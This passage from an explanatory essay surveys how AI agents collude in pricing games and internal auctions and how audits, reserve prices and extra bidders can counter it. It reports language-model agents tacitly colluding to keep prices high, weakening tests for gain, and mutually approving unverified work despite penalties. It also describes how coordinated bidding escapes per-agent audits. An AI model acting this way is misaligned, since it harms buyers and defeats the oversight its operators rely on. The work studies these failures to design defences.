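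The organisation still has to decide which agents belong to the same lineage, because developers can branch and fine-tune agents as well as copy them. If every agent on the same model belonged to one lineage, Growth, Quality and Cost might all have to share a budget. But if a small change to a prompt started a new lineage, agents could easily get around the rule.

Outside suppliers can hide their connections too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, studied auctions in which bidders compete to build blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They grouped 40 bidding names into 23 operators or unmatched bidders. With the names grouped, the market was as concentrated as one with about four equal-sized bidders, rather than about 15, by a standard measure.

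### How bidders keep a price down

Agents engage in *collusion* when they coordinate to gain at the expense of whoever they trade with. Suppose two testers each value a coder's finished work at 9 credits, after their own costs. If they compete, the price rises to about 9. If both bid 1 and a random draw settles the tie, each wins half the jobs and makes 8 credits on each job it wins, an average of 4 across all jobs.

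Either tester could bid slightly more and take nearly 8 on the next job for certain. But the other would then go back to bidding 9, and neither would make a profit again. If δ is the chance that another job follows each one, keeping bids low is worthwhile when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 8

so δ has to be at least one half. With n testers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten. The testers don't need to exchange messages, because it is enough that each expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

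Bidders can also lower a price just by bidding alike. If two bids in a first-price auction are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner pays 2/3 on average when the bids are independent, but 1/2 when they are always equal. Xu and colleagues point out that two agents running on the same model may bid alike because they respond similarly to the same data.

### Language models in pricing games

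Most experiments have studied sellers that keep prices high, which is the same problem from the other side of the market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, each controlled by a language model told to maximise long-run profit. The sellers saw one another's past prices but couldn't communicate. Each product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level.

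| Sellers | Average profit index | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 17 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 16 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 5 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 4 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 19 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 3 of 20 |

The GPT sellers made little profit because their high average price, 2.62, drove customers away. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

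Some of the high prices may reflect the models' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. After 30 rounds, both models rarely changed their prices, and when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price only about one time in five.

What agents see can also affect whether they keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studied a market where customers bought only from the cheapest seller and where ordinary learning programs usually end up pricing near cost. Language models that set a price every round after reading both sellers' price histories could keep prices high. Models that worked from summaries and chose a spread of prices every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. An internal market could therefore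 give bidders summaries of their own results instead of their rivals' full bidding records. However, the two set-ups differed in several ways, and prices could stay above cost when agents with different set-ups competed.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on the prices agents set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested two prompts in two-seller markets with DeepSeek-V3.1, running each 21 times. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, and in 29% when it encouraged exploration and mentioned that lower prices can increase sales.

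In Keppo, Li and colleagues' *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the agents' time horizon had a similar effect. Two agents told to value future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two that valued only immediate profit charged almost exactly that price. A pair with one of each charged about 10% more than the competitive price. Scoring bidders on each job separately might therefore reduce collusion, although it also removes a sole buyer's reason to keep its suppliers in business.

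*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sellers that colluded more frequently made less profit overall, so collusion can harm buyers without helping sellers.

### Do agents on the same model collude more?

Copies of one model might collude more easily because each can predict how the other will react. Lee's results give little support for this. Collusion averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one seller of each model was much less collusive than the same-model average, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the seven mixed markets Lee tested.

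Xu and colleagues did find that agents on the same model bid slightly more alike in first-price auctions. They made 60 agents by giving each of 20 models three different prompts, and ran 200 rounds at several temperature settings. At a low temperature, after controlling for everything the bidders could see about each job, bids by two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.053. For agents on different models, it was almost exactly zero. The same-model correlation has little effect on prices, since if bids are normally distributed, it shrinks the gap between the higher of two bids and the average by less than 3%. At a temperature of 1, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero.

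Keppo and colleagues paired a larger and a smaller model and found prices 21% above the competitive level, about the same as for two equal models. When they paired a language model with a simple trial-and-error program, prices were 2% to 8% above that level. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared three same-model pairs with three mixed pairs in a market where firms choose quantities. According to Lee's summary, the same-model pairs did not collude more than the mixed pairs.

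Buying agents from several suppliers is therefore weak protection on its own. Testing the exact combination of models before using it may be more useful, since Gemini and Claude together were more collusive on average than either was alone.

### Random audits

An owner can check a random sample of jobs and penalise any agent it catches. According to *Institutional AI*, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must be at least as large as the gain for this to deter collusion. The same reasoning applies to gaming. Suppose Quality gains 8 by weakening a test. If the company audits one job in ten and an audit finds the change half the time, the penalty has to be at least 160. An agent can't lose more than it has, so the company may need to audit more often. The penalty should also apply to the agent's whole lineage, or a copy with a clean record could carry on.

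The agents have to understand what the penalty is for. When Cahyono deducted 10 points for each unverified approval without explanation, pairs still approved each other's work in 66% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model. When a message named the violation, the rate fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. The deduction only cancelled the usual reward, so a larger deduction might have worked better.

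Ending the reward after an audit may be too late to stop agents from approving each other's work. Even after a notice that the rewards had ended, pairs did so in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. Replacing one agent stopped mutual approval only when there was no reward. With the reward still running, mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 cases, even though the new agent ran on a different model. After the reward stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended mutual approval completely, but the company would also lose anything useful they had learned.

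An audit that examines one agent at a time can miss collusion. Xu and colleagues prove that if agents coordinate only by bidding alike, each agent's own record can look exactly like an honest bidder's. The company therefore has to compare agents with one another, but honest agents' bids can also move together. In the Ethereum auctions, a test that wrongly flagged only 5% of apparently unconnected pairs would have missed any correlation below about 0.5, however much data it used.

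### Reserve prices and extra bidders

A *reserve price* is the lowest price a seller will accept. If the coder won't sell for less than 6, the two testers can no longer buy its work for 1, but they can still collude to buy it at 6 instead of competing up to 9. A reserve can also block useful work. If a difficult job is worth only 5 to the best tester, it won't sell at 6. To set a reserve, the company therefore needs a rough idea of each job's value, which the auction was supposed to provide.

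Another defence is to add a bidder that doesn't collude. Garra compared several remedies and found that adding a seller that set random prices had the strongest effect. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and a warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't remove the problem. In an internal auction, a random bidder might win work it can't do, so the in-house bidder that Trivedi and colleagues suggest would be safer.

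Adding competitors can also reduce collusion, but it doesn't always. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Those sellers were separate agents, each maximising its own profit. Five copies that share one lineage's budget would have no reason to bid against each other.
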